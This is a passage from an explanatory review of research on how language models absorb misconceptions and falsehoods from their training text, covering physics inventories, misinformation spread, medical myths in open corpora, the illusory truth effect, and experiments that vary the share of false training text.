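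We would expect this if models learn physics from mostly correct text, but also if they reason well enough to work out the answer whatever people usually write. This test can't distinguish the two explanations. Weaker models are more informative here, and they do seem to resemble students more. Tufino and colleagues note that an earlier study gave a chatbot the Force Concept Inventory and found that the chatbot's wrong answers often mirrored common misconceptions.

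Tufino and colleagues also found that a chatbot's errors on a question concentrate on one option, while students' errors are more spread out. This difference is weak evidence about misconceptions, because asking one chatbot the same question 30 times is more like interviewing one student 30 times than testing a class, and a single student would also tend to repeat an answer.

### Errors of translation, image reading and reasoning

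Tufino and colleagues asked the chatbots to describe the picture, then reason, then answer, so they could usually see where an error began. GPT-5.2 did badly on one question because of its translation. The Italian original used the phrase *solidale al corpo*, or attached to the body, which the English version translated as "comoving", a word with a special meaning in relativity. GPT-5.2 answered wrongly 97 percent of the time, although 87 percent of the students had answered correctly. With "attached" instead, it answered correctly 80 percent of the time. Both Gemini models were right every time with either wording.

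Misread pictures caused most of the other failures. One question shows a drone flying straight across a river while a boat travels along it, and asks how fast the drone moves as seen from the boat. The two directions are at right angles, so the drone must appear faster from the boat than from the bank. About 84 percent of students got this right. GPT-5.2 replied all 30 times that the answer depends on the actual speeds. It had described the drone as flying partly along the river, and its reply would have been correct if that were so. Turning on reasoning hardly helped, presumably because the model still misread the picture.

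Reasoning errors followed a different pattern. GPT-5.2 was wrong 40 percent of the time when asked how a swinging pendulum moves once its support is in free fall. In those answers, it concluded that the pendulum would move in a straight line, then chose "parabolic motion" as the closest option. It was right every time with reasoning on. Calculation errors are rare in this inventory because its questions need almost no arithmetic.

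A much larger study points to the same weakness with pictures. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) gave an older model, GPT-4o, screenshots of 54 physics inventories in up to 35 languages. It correctly answered 81 percent of the text-only questions, 79 percent of those with an unneeded picture, and 49 percent of those with an essential picture. Students don't usually have this difficulty, so a low score on an inventory with many diagrams is poor evidence that a model shares their misconceptions.

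GPT-4o answered 74 percent of the Force Concept Inventory correctly in Portuguese but only 20 percent in Punjabi, which is no better than guessing. Yet the same questions tended to be hard in every language. When GPT-4o failed all three attempts at a question in English, it answered only 18 percent of the translated versions correctly, compared with 82 percent when it succeeded all three times. If its errors came from what people write in each language, the hard questions should differ more between languages. But this is weak evidence against that explanation, because the instructions were in English and GPT-4o often switched to English in its replies.

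GPT-4o also repeated its mistakes. When all three attempts at a question were wrong, it chose the same option each time in 53 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent expected from random choice among four wrong options. Kortemeyer and colleagues didn't check whether these were the options that students prefer, so the repetition could equally come from a misread diagram.

A fair test for shared misconceptions would therefore use unpublished questions without pictures, in the language the students used and in several wordings. In the Trento data, the best remaining candidate for a shared misconception is a question on which 43 percent of students chose the same wrong option. GPT-5.2 gave that answer in four of 30 attempts, and the Gemini models never did.

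## How falsehoods spread, and which of them reach the training text

A child can come up with the two-force explanation of the coin alone, but almost everyone who believes that vaccines contain microchips got the idea from other people. Research on how such claims spread could help predict which falsehoods appear in a language model's training text, provided that the claims people pass on are also the ones they write down.

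### What makes a false claim travel

The best-known evidence comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which traced about 126,000 Twitter retweet chains, from 2006 to 2017, of claims that fact-checking organizations had investigated. Users were 70 percent more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, even after the study adjusted for the original poster's followers and activity. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds about equally, so they don't explain the difference.

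Novelty may be part of the explanation. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false rumors differed more in topic than true ones did from the tweets users had seen in the previous 60 days. Replies to false rumors also expressed more surprise and disgust. The false rumors themselves contain more words of disgust and fear, according to *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*. These findings don't show that novelty or emotion causes people to retweet, as Vosoughi and colleagues acknowledge about novelty.

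Later work has qualified these results. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people. According to Stanford News (2021), if two stories each reached 100 people, nobody could tell from the pattern of sharing which one was false. False stories seem to differ from true ones mainly in how likely each reader is to pass them on.

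The choice of claims also affects the result. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, studied 15,256 tweets that ordinary users had checked, and estimated that misleading tweets received 37 percent fewer retweets than the rest. These users tended to check tweets from accounts with many followers, while professional fact-checkers tend to pick rumors from less influential accounts. But users labeled only 6 percent of the tweets "not misleading", and tweets that someone chose to check and then cleared are hardly typical of true tweets. Vosoughi and colleagues had already tested for selection bias by having three students check 13,240 retweet chains that no fact-checking organization had covered, and the results were nearly identical to their main findings. False rumors probably spread further than true ones, but this may not hold for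 everything that people post.

Alarming content does not always spread more. *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (2023) found that misleading tweets spread less when people considered them harmful and more when people found them believable. In *Truth over falsehood*, Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 4,607 people and found that participants were more willing to share messages written to be true than messages written to be false. Positive emotion was one of the main reasons for sharing.

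Retelling is closer than retweeting to what fills a training corpus, because each person who retells a story in their own words adds a new text, while a retweet only copies a post. Psychologists study retelling with transmission chains, which work like the telephone game: each participant reads a story and rewrites it for the next. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, ran 360 chains of three people, using pairs of stories that differed in one detail. People preserved more of a story when the detail was negative or described a threat, but a disgusting detail made no difference. When Acerbi asked 1,200 other people whether they would share the same stories online, only the negative detail made them more willing to share. He suggests that such preferences are stronger in retelling, which requires memory, than in sharing. An earlier experiment that he reviews found that people preserved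 stories about bloodletting better than stories about another treatment when retelling them, which may help explain why such a harmful practice was popular.

### Models that retell stories

Language models show some of the same biases. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, had an early version of ChatGPT summarize stories from five experiments with people, then summarize its own summaries, for three steps in all. ChatGPT retained a larger share of content that was negative, social, threatening or consistent with gender stereotypes than of other content. In a report on an imaginary running shoe, for instance, it tended to keep the warning that the strap can cause sprained ankles and drop the remark that the fabric may smell. The difference was 52 percentage points for threats but only 6 for gender stereotypes.

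Acerbi and Stubbersfield infer that human writing favors such content and that the model learned the preference from it. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. Most of them used a single story, and a sensible summary of a report about shoes would mention sprained ankles before smells even without such a preference.

A newer model made texts calmer as it retold them. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through 100 successive copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, each told to share the important parts with the next. About nine of the 26 details in a news story about library renovations survived. Names mostly remained, but quotations and hedges, such as a councilman's view that the budget was "likely to increase", mostly disappeared. An excited job announcement, partly in capital letters, fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale of emotional intensity.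 This is compatible with the ChatGPT result, which is about which facts survive, not tone. A model that rewrites a frightening rumor might still repeat the threat, but in a calmer tone.

### What people write and what they believe

Even a false claim that spreads widely may appear in training text mostly where people are correcting it, because what people write differs from what they believe. Science teachers have good reason to write that the Earth's distance from the sun doesn't cause the seasons, but someone who thinks it does has little reason to write about it.

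A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Let b be the proportion of people who believe a false claim, and let k be how many endorsing documents each believer writes, on average, for every opposing document that each other person writes. The support share is then

s = bk / (bk + 1 − b)

Suppose that 60 percent of people believe a famous myth, but each of the others writes about it five times as much. Then k = 0.2 and s = 0.12/0.52, or 23 percent. Now suppose that only 2 percent believe an obscure claim, but k = 100 because some of them sell a product based on it. Then s = 2/2.98, or 67 percent. A model that reproduced the balance of the text would assert the obscure falsehood far more often, although thirty times as many people believe the famous one. The fifty psychology myths that chatbots mostly rejected are extreme examples of famous myths, since they come from a book written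 to refute them.

What people share is also a poor guide to what they believe. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 participants and found that people rate true news about 1.1 standard deviations more accurate than false news.

Recent falsehoods may not yet have attracted many debunkers. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* examined 60 million tweets from around the time of the 2017 French presidential election. It counted 4,888 shares of links to fake stories and 1,275 shares of links to articles debunking them. If each share counted as a document, 79 percent of the documents would support the falsehoods. The true figure is probably lower, because the count may have missed debunks in newspapers other than *Le Monde*.

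### Twelve medical claims in three training corpora

Where a model's training text is public, researchers can measure support share directly. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) did this in *Diagnosing our datasets* for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, using the open corpora RedPajama, Dolma and C4.

For each claim they chose two keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and searched for documents that contained both. Because long pages often mention two common words in unrelated places, they kept only documents with the keywords within 200 characters of each other, up to 100 per claim. GPT-4o then sorted these into documents that supported the claim, opposed it or did neither. The support share is

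R<sub>support</sub> = n<sub>support</sub> / (n<sub>support</sub> + n<sub>against</sub>)

Many of the documents that took no side were low-quality pages, such as long lists of terms. To estimate how many documents in the whole corpus endorse a claim, Jia and colleagues computed

N<sub>support</sub> = n<sub>support</sub> / (n<sub>support</sub> + n<sub>against</sub> + n<sub>unknown</sub>) × ρ<sub>close</sub> × N<sub>total</sub>

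Here N<sub>total</sub> is the number of documents that contain both keywords, and ρ<sub>close</sub> is the fraction of examined documents in which the keywords were close together.

The table gives their results for Dolma, the corpus behind the OLMo model they tested. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Keywords | Support share | Endorsing documents | Opposing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
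| Magnet therapy, arthritis | 66% | 330 | 170 |
| Fluoride, cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 3,200 |
| Gerson therapy (a strict diet), cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Antiperspirant, breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| Vaccines, autism | 31% | 46,000 | 100,000 |
| Ivermectin, COVID | 30% | 27,000 | 63,000 |
| Masks, oxygenation | 29% | 390 | 950 |
| Chelation, autism | 23% | 990 | 3,300 |
| Chelation, cancer | 20% | 780 | 3,100 |
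| 5G, COVID | 13% | 7,000 | 47,000 |
| MMS (a bleach solution), autism | 6% | 120 | 1,900 |
| Vaccines, microchips | 4% | 330 | 7,900 |

The endorsing documents in Dolma came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Very few were research papers, medical encyclopedias or forums for clinicians. This fits the idea that some claims may appear in training text largely in the words of the people selling them. Developers usually filter web text for profanity and hate speech, which would leave most of these pages in place.

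Jia and colleagues then asked four general-purpose models about each claim in two ways. The neutral question was whether there was any evidence for the claim, and the presupposing question assumed the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" (Chelation removes metals from the body.) The models were Alpaca, OLMo Instruct and Flan T5, which had open training corpora, and LLaMA 3.1 Instruct, which did not. All four are small by current standards.

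| Answers from the four models | Denied the claim | Neutral | Supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 85% | 4% | 10% |
| Presupposing question | 54% | 13% | 31% |

Each row covers 48 answers, from four models on twelve claims, so the number of supportive answers rose from about five to fifteen. When asked neutrally about chelation for cancer, all four models wrote that no reliable evidence supports it. When asked how it works, Flan T5 wrote that doctors use it for cancer, while Alpaca and LLaMA suggested that it might help before mentioning the lack of evidence. Models with extra medical training did no better overall. Their answers supported 17 percent of the claims after neutral questions and 27 percent after questions that presupposed the claim.

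### Raw count against support share

About 46,000 documents in Dolma endorse a link between vaccines and autism, nearly 140 times as many as endorse magnet therapy for arthritis. About 100,000 documents oppose the vaccine claim, and about 170 oppose the magnet claim. If the number of endorsements determined what a model says, the vaccine claim should be a much more common error than the magnet claim. A model that instead reproduced the balance of documents taking a side would endorse the vaccine claim 31 percent of the time and the magnet claim 66 percent.

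The answers about magnets favor support share. None of the three models with open corpora denied that magnet therapy works for arthritis or that fluoridated water raises cancer risk, and the fluoride claim also had a high support share in every corpus. Each share is estimated from at most 100 documents, so the margin of error for the vaccine and magnet claims is at least nine percentage points. But their shares differ by 35 points, and the magnet claim also had the higher share in RedPajama and C4.

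The result could have other causes. Relief from arthritis is a modest claim, and a model might accept it for the same reason a reader would. Support share also can't explain every error. Only 4 percent of the documents that take a side say that vaccines contain microchips, yet Alpaca and Flan T5 gave technical-sounding explanations when asked how vaccines contain them.

Across all 12 claims, the evidence is weak. Jia and colleagues scored a denial as 0, a neutral answer as 1 and a supportive answer as 2, then added the scores for the two questions. The rank correlation with these scores was 0.28 for support share and −0.20 for raw count. With 12 claims, chance would produce a correlation above 0.59 or below −0.59 about one time in twenty, so neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Jia and colleagues also split the claims into halves by support share. OLMo scored four points on the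 half with higher support shares and two on the other half, a difference that one supportive answer in place of a denial would produce. Alpaca's difference was larger, nine points against three. If the true correlation is 0.28, a study would need about 100 claims to have a good chance of detecting it.

Raw count does predict what models know when nobody disputes the answer. In the same paper, models' accuracy at expanding medical abbreviations had rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.72 with the estimated number of documents that used the abbreviation in the right sense. Hardly any documents deny that HTN stands for hypertension, so there are too few opposing documents to offset the count. If training works as the cross-entropy loss implies, opposing documents must affect what models learn about disputed claims. That argument is a better reason than the 12 claims to expect support share to predict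 errors.

### Falsehoods that models write

Models now write some of the text that later models will be trained on, and they introduce errors when they rewrite text. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models translate texts back and forth, for example between English and Thai, and found that longer chains of translation distorted the content more.

In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) tested what happens to a false claim when models' articles become sources for new articles. Four models wrote short articles about 12 facts, using sources that gave the false version three times as often as the true one. After two rounds, Liu split the process into two branches. The sources in one branch included the previous round's articles, while the other branch used more outside material instead.

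By the fifth round, 92 of 96 articles in the first branch and 85 of 96 in the second contained the complete false claim. Far fewer endorsed it, 14 in the first branch and 22 in the second. Many articles instead reported the claim as something other people say. For example, one article about a NASA briefing held in Washington said, "Most community posts place the event in Houston".

The increase from 85 to 92 is small, and one model, Kimi-K2.6, accounted for six of the seven additional articles. The sources were so heavily weighted toward the falsehood that there was little room for an increase. When Liu removed the false detail from the returned articles, later articles repeated it about as often as before, probably because the outside sources still contained it. The experiment shows what models write from false sources, but Liu didn't train any model on the articles to see what it would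 learn.

In the measure that Jia and colleagues used, a classifier would probably place a report of what "most community posts" say among the documents that take no side, so articles of this kind would not count toward the support share. Next-token training would still make the false location more probable in similar contexts. The attribution may also be lost, since Ghafouri and Ferrara found that long chains strip attributions away, and a later rewrite could then state the falsehood as fact. A developer who removed only documents that endorse a false claim would leave these articles in the training text.

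## Repetition and how often a model meets a claim

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, even without evidence for it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. A language model should also become more likely to assert a claim that its training text repeats, but for a different reason, so the effect may differ in size and occur under different conditions.

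### The illusory truth effect in people

In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked college students to rate how certain they were that 60 plausible but obscure statements were true or false. One of the false statements was that the capybara is the largest marsupial. The students did this three times, two weeks apart, with the same 20 statements and 40 new ones each time. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7, while ratings of the others did not change. Repetition raised ratings of both true and false statements.

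The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a statement. A statement is easier to process the second time. True statements also tend to be easy to process, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) cites supporting evidence that people rate statements as truer when the font is easy to read.

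Knowing the right answer doesn't prevent the effect. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised people's truth ratings for claims like the one that Scots wear a short pleated skirt called a sari, even when those people could name the skirt correctly. They didn't necessarily come to believe the claim, since a rating can rise and still be on the "false" side of the scale.

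Repetition has a small but reliable effect on how true people judge a statement to be. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. An earlier synthesis of 51 studies had put the figure between 0.39 and 0.53, depending on the method. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for trivia and similar statements (0.41). It was only 0.10 when people had judged whether the statements were true the first time they read them.

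Most of these studies repeated a statement only a few times. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked them a week later how true each one was. Ratings kept rising with more repetitions, but by less and less, roughly following the curve

rating = a + b log(n + 1)

where n is the number of times a person had seen the statement, and a and b are constants. On this curve, going from one viewing to three adds as much as going from nine to nineteen.

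### Copying frequencies

The reason to expect an effect of repetition in a language model is the training loss, not fluency. Suppose that a model's training text answers the same question many times, and let n(answer) be the number of documents that give a particular answer. As in the seasons example, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model copies the frequencies:

p(answer | question) = n(answer) / Σ n

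where the sum runs over all the answers that the documents give. The table applies the formula to the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, though people often name Sydney. The document counts are invented.

| Documents for Canberra | Documents for Sydney | Predicted probability of "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 90 | 20 | 18% |
| 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 900 | 110 | 11% |

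Ten more documents supporting Sydney raise its probability by eight percentage points when there are 100 documents in total, but by only one point when there are 1,000. The effect of adding documents depends on how many others contradict them, which is why support share matters more than raw count in the formula. The experiments on people have no equivalent of these opposing documents, because participants see a statement repeated but not contradicted.

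The formula also predicts diminishing returns from repetition. When there are ten documents for Canberra, the first document for Sydney adds nine points and the tenth adds fewer than three. A model whose errors levelled off in this way would resemble Hassan and Barber's participants, but the resemblance would not be evidence that they share a mechanism.

How often a falsehood appears in a model's answers also depends on how the model selects each token. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, describe two common methods: always taking the most probable next token, or drawing one at random according to the probabilities. If a model gave "Sydney" a probability of 40 percent and another token a higher one, it would never produce "Sydney" under the first method but would produce it 40 percent of the time under the second. Under the first method, a small change in the training text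 could make the model always produce "Sydney" instead.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula treats all documents as answers to one question, but people word questions and answers in many ways. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) trained four models on facts with two conflicting answers. GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, close to the even split the formula predicts for equally common answers. But when the researchers reworded the prompts, GPT-2 XL gave both answers to the same item in 48 percent of cases, and the other three models did so in more than 65 percent. This is only a mild failure of the formula, since a slight change in wording can change which answer a model gives when the two are almost equally probable.

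A model also learns which kinds of writers make which claims. How often it repeats a claim may therefore differ from how often the claim appears in its training text overall, both when it continues an atlas and when it continues a casual forum post.

The formula also gives early and late training documents equal weight, although later documents can undo some of what earlier ones did. Chang and Bergen note that developers avoid repeating documents in pretraining where they can. Repetitions of a claim therefore come mostly from different documents scattered through the training text, and the effect of a rare claim may fade between appearances.

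A small model can't store how often each answer to every question appears in its training text. It may fall back on a broader pattern, such as the tendency of capitals to be large, famous cities, and name Sydney as Australia's capital even if that error is rare in the text. A larger model's answers should match the frequencies in the text more closely, including the frequencies of rare falsehoods.

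Despite these problems, frequency is a useful guide. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) cites work by Kandpal and colleagues (2023) as evidence that frequency predicts how accurate models are about facts. The formula also gives a baseline for finding other influences, such as the preference models often show for a correct answer over an equally common wrong one.

### An experiment that varied the dose

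In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) directly measured how the share of false texts in training affects a model. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on texts about 52 facts. Many of the facts came from general-knowledge questions that psychologists had used to study the illusory truth effect. Each fact had a plausible false version, such as that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck. The texts imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, social media and academic writing. In different runs, 10, 50, 90 or 100 percent of the texts gave the false version, and the rest gave the true one.

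Churina and colleagues sorted the models' answers into correct, false and ambiguous. Typically, 25 to 35 percent were ambiguous. The third column of the table gives false answers as a share of the correct and false answers combined, assuming that 30 percent of all answers were ambiguous in every run.

| False share of the training text | False answers | False answers, leaving out ambiguous ones | Prediction from copying frequencies |
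|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about 7–13% | 10% |
| 50% | 27–33% | about 39–47% | 50% |
| 90% or 100% | 55–64% | about 79–91% | 90% or 100% |

The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55 percent for all mixtures of 50 percent or more, but its detailed results show that figure only for the 90 and 100 percent mixtures.

On average, the models came fairly close to copying the frequencies. They gave somewhat fewer false answers than predicted at the higher doses, as expected if their earlier learning still had some influence. But the same average over 52 facts could arise if the models' answers changed completely on some facts and not at all on others, so the match only modestly supports the formula. Model size made little difference within this range, although the largest model gave the most false answers at the highest doses.

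Churina and colleagues emphasize that models preferred the true answer for a long stretch of training and then switched abruptly to the false one. They interpret this as a threshold of exposure beyond which the false version takes over. Part of the abruptness may come from the scoring. They recorded which answer had the higher probability, so a gradual change would look like a jump when the two probabilities crossed. The experiment also doesn't locate a threshold in the proportion of false text, since it tested no proportions between 10 and 50 percent.

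The results also suggest that recent training text affects a model much more than older text. The models' preferences shifted more on common, concrete facts than on specialized ones, although the original pretraining text must have stated the common facts far more often. If every document had equal influence, the common facts should have been the hardest to change. When all the new text was false, the models' preferences began to shift after about 1,000 training steps, or at most about a million tokens, compared with the trillions used in pretraining.

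An ordinary update to a model would probably do less damage, because false statements of any one fact would make up a tiny part of the new text. Here the models were trained only on text about the 52 facts. Some became much worse at a test of common sense, and late in training, their explanations of false answers broke down into fragments and repeated phrases. But the lack of other text probably doesn't fully explain the damage. Ordinary web pages made up half of the new training text for the model that learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F.

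The experiment also cannot show whether raw count or support share matters more, because replacing true texts with false ones raised both. A better test would keep the number of false texts fixed and add true ones. The model should then give fewer false answers if support share matters, while the added texts should make no difference if only the raw count matters.

### Repetition inside a conversation

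A claim can also appear several times in one conversation. Those repetitions influence the model's next words only while they remain in the conversation, whereas a claim repeated in training can affect every later conversation.

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-3 shows the illusory truth effect when statements are repeated within a prompt. They considered training GPT-3 on the statements, but thought this would resemble learning facts at school more than the usual experiment. They wrote 100 new statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", and ran the same test on 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful they were), then rated another 32, half of which had appeared in the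 first round. GPT-3 has no memory between prompts, so its second prompt listed the statements it had already rated, along with its ratings.

Griffin and colleagues described the effect of an earlier exposure as

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is a statement's average rating when new, r′ is its average rating after exposure, and 3.5 is the midpoint of the six-point scale. For truth ratings, people had an offset of 0.26 and a tilt of −0.15, while GPT-3 had an offset of 0.54 and a tilt of −0.18. A statement that people rated 2 when new would gain about half a point, and one they rated 5 would gain almost nothing. For GPT-3, a statement first rated 2 would gain about 0.8, and one first rated 5 would gain about 0.3. Neither people nor GPT-3 showed a reliable rise in ratings of interest, importance or sentiment.

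Truth ratings also did not rise when the participant had already rated the same statement for truth. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that an early truth judgment weakens the effect in people. For GPT-3, a simpler explanation is that it could copy its earlier truth rating from the prompt.

Newer models do not consistently show the human pattern. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four small models act as social media users. Each model read five feeds of four posts and could comment on, share or ignore each post. One post appeared in all five feeds. The model then rated that post's statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. They used statements written by Griffin and colleagues and collected 336,000 ratings. They wanted to distinguish the illusory truth effect from a mere exposure effect, in which familiarity raises ratings of all kinds.

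| Change in rating after repetition | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. Qwen shows a mere exposure effect, because its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. Llama's truth ratings rose very slightly, and GPT-5-nano's did not change measurably. But Gemma's importance and sentiment ratings also rose considerably, which did not happen with the people Griffin and colleagues tested. Gemma's result therefore looks like a general familiarity effect plus an additional effect on truth ratings.

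The social media setting may have contributed to the rise. A model that had shared a post might rate it as true to stay consistent with what it had written, and that effect would come from its own behavior rather than from repetition. The models also never rated the posts they had seen only once, so the study can't show whether five appearances raise ratings more than one does. Varying the number of appearances, as Hassan and Barber did with people, would answer that question.

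## Consistent falsehoods and scattered errors

If half of the documents that answer a question are wrong, their errors may all agree or all differ. A model that copies frequencies would give the true answer a probability of 50 percent in either case. But a model that finds patterns can learn a false rule once and use it to predict every wrong answer that follows from it, while it has to memorize random errors one at a time. Misconceptions are systematic, so a language model should learn them more easily than scattered errors.

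"Systematic" can mean that many writers give the same wrong answer to one question, as with a popular myth, or that one false rule produces wrong answers to many questions. Researchers have tested these two patterns separately.

### When wrong answers agree

Suppose 40 documents give a person's correct birthplace and 60 give a wrong one. If all 60 name the same town, a model that copies these frequencies and always gives its most probable answer will be wrong. If they name 60 different towns, the model will be right, even though most of the documents are wrong.

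When people's errors are scattered, a model trained on their work can become more accurate than any of them. *Transcendence* (2024) describes a chess model that played better than the players whose games it was trained on, because their varied mistakes cancelled out. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained GPT-2 on paragraphs by 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew 20 percent of the facts and was wrong at random about the rest. The model completed more than 80 percent of the facts correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. When it drew answers at random according to their probabilities, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

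Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often hold the same misconceptions, so a majority vote won't reliably remove them. Scattered errors can also cancel out without any preference for the truth. To find out whether training itself favors true answers, researchers need a measure that scattered errors can't inflate.

### A score that flatters the model

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 million to 3.08 billion weights from scratch on text containing both correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. In the main experiments, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

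One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. A random error might give 2x + 11. A coherent error comes from using the same false rule on every problem of that type in the text. For example, the rule a(b + c) = ab + c gives 2x + 5.

The usual test compares the probability a model gives the correct solution with the probability it gives one wrong solution, and counts how often the correct one is higher. Suppose half the solutions in the training text are correct, the wrong ones are split evenly among N forms, and the model merely copies these frequencies. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N. With N = 1 the two tie, but with N = 2 the correct solution is always more probable, by 0.5 to 0.25, so the model gets a perfect score with no bias toward the truth.

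Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the program generating the errors could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false<sub>i</sub>))

A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50 percent on this measure for any N, so a higher score means training favored the correct solution. The table compares the two measures for a model with 3.5 million weights, trained on text that used one, two or ten false rules at random.

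| False rules (N) | Each wrong solution, if the model copies frequencies | Measured pairwise score | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 47% | 48% |
| 2 | 25% | 79% | 48% |
| 10 | 5% | 90% | 39% |

Adding a second rule raised the pairwise score by 32 points but did not change the share. The lower share with ten rules is partly an artifact, because small models assign some probability to every wrong solution on the list.

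### Random errors against one false rule

The next table gives the main results. The last column includes only problems whose correct and false solutions have the same length.

| Weights | Random errors: pairwise score | Random errors: share | One false rule: share | One false rule: share at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
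| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models modestly preferred the correct solution, and the smaller ones showed no preference. The smaller models' shares below 50 percent don't mean that they preferred errors, since in a similar test a model with 3.5 million weights gave about a third of its probability to wrong solutions even though its training text contained none. The size at which the preference appears is uncertain. On a second set of problems, the share at 86 million weights was nearly the same (59.4 percent), but the preference appeared from 12 million weights.

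When the false solutions all followed one rule, the correct solutions had no advantage at any model size. The shares are slightly below 50 percent mainly because the false solutions were on average 0.58 tokens shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. At equal length, the shares are close to 50 percent.

When the false rule was more common than the truth, the models followed it. They preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when it made up 60 percent of the training solutions, and in 90 percent when it made up 80 percent. Random errors misled the models much less. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still had a share of 36 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected if the models had simply copied the training frequencies.

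The correct solution did have an advantage over one false rule, which added a fixed number to the result of the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the solution correct. The correct solution's share was 55.6 percent at 86 million weights and 62.6 percent at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. One possibility is that the model kept learning correct arithmetic from the other steps, which made the false step an exception to a pattern it had already learned. Many real misconceptions also appear in text that is otherwise accurate, so this result may matter more than its place in the experiments suggests.

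### Simple errors or predictable errors

Krestnikov began with the idea that training a model resembles compressing its training text. Correct arithmetic takes little space to describe, while random errors have to be listed one by one. A false rule can be about as short as the true one, and compression would then give no reason to prefer either. If this explanation is right, models should also reject a false rule more strongly the longer it takes to describe.

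Krestnikov ran two experiments to test this and has withdrawn both as evidence for compression. One was the comparison of one, two and ten rules, in which only the flawed pairwise score rose. The other used a single false rule that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. The correct solution's share rose from 56 to 72 percent as the rule grew longer when it was measured against only the wrong solution that appeared in the text, but it was 56, 52, 53 and 51 percent when measured against every wrong solution the rule could have produced. The models hadn't fully learned the longer rules, so they spread their probability over several wrong solutions, which looked like a preference for the truth on the first measure.

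A further experiment suggests that the correct solution's share depends on whether the model can predict the error. Krestnikov kept the same list of about 17 or 18 possible wrong solutions per problem and changed how they were chosen for the training text. When the choice was random, the correct solution's share was 54 to 57 percent in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, the share fell to between 43 and 45 percent. It was 48 or 49 percent when the error depended on two or three digits, a pattern that is harder to learn.

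The correct solution still received 64 to 72 percent of the probability split between it and the wrong solution that the one-digit pattern selected, so this result doesn't establish that the models came to prefer the false solutions. The pattern may just have made the models less confident in the right answer, and the data that Krestnikov saved can't rule this out.

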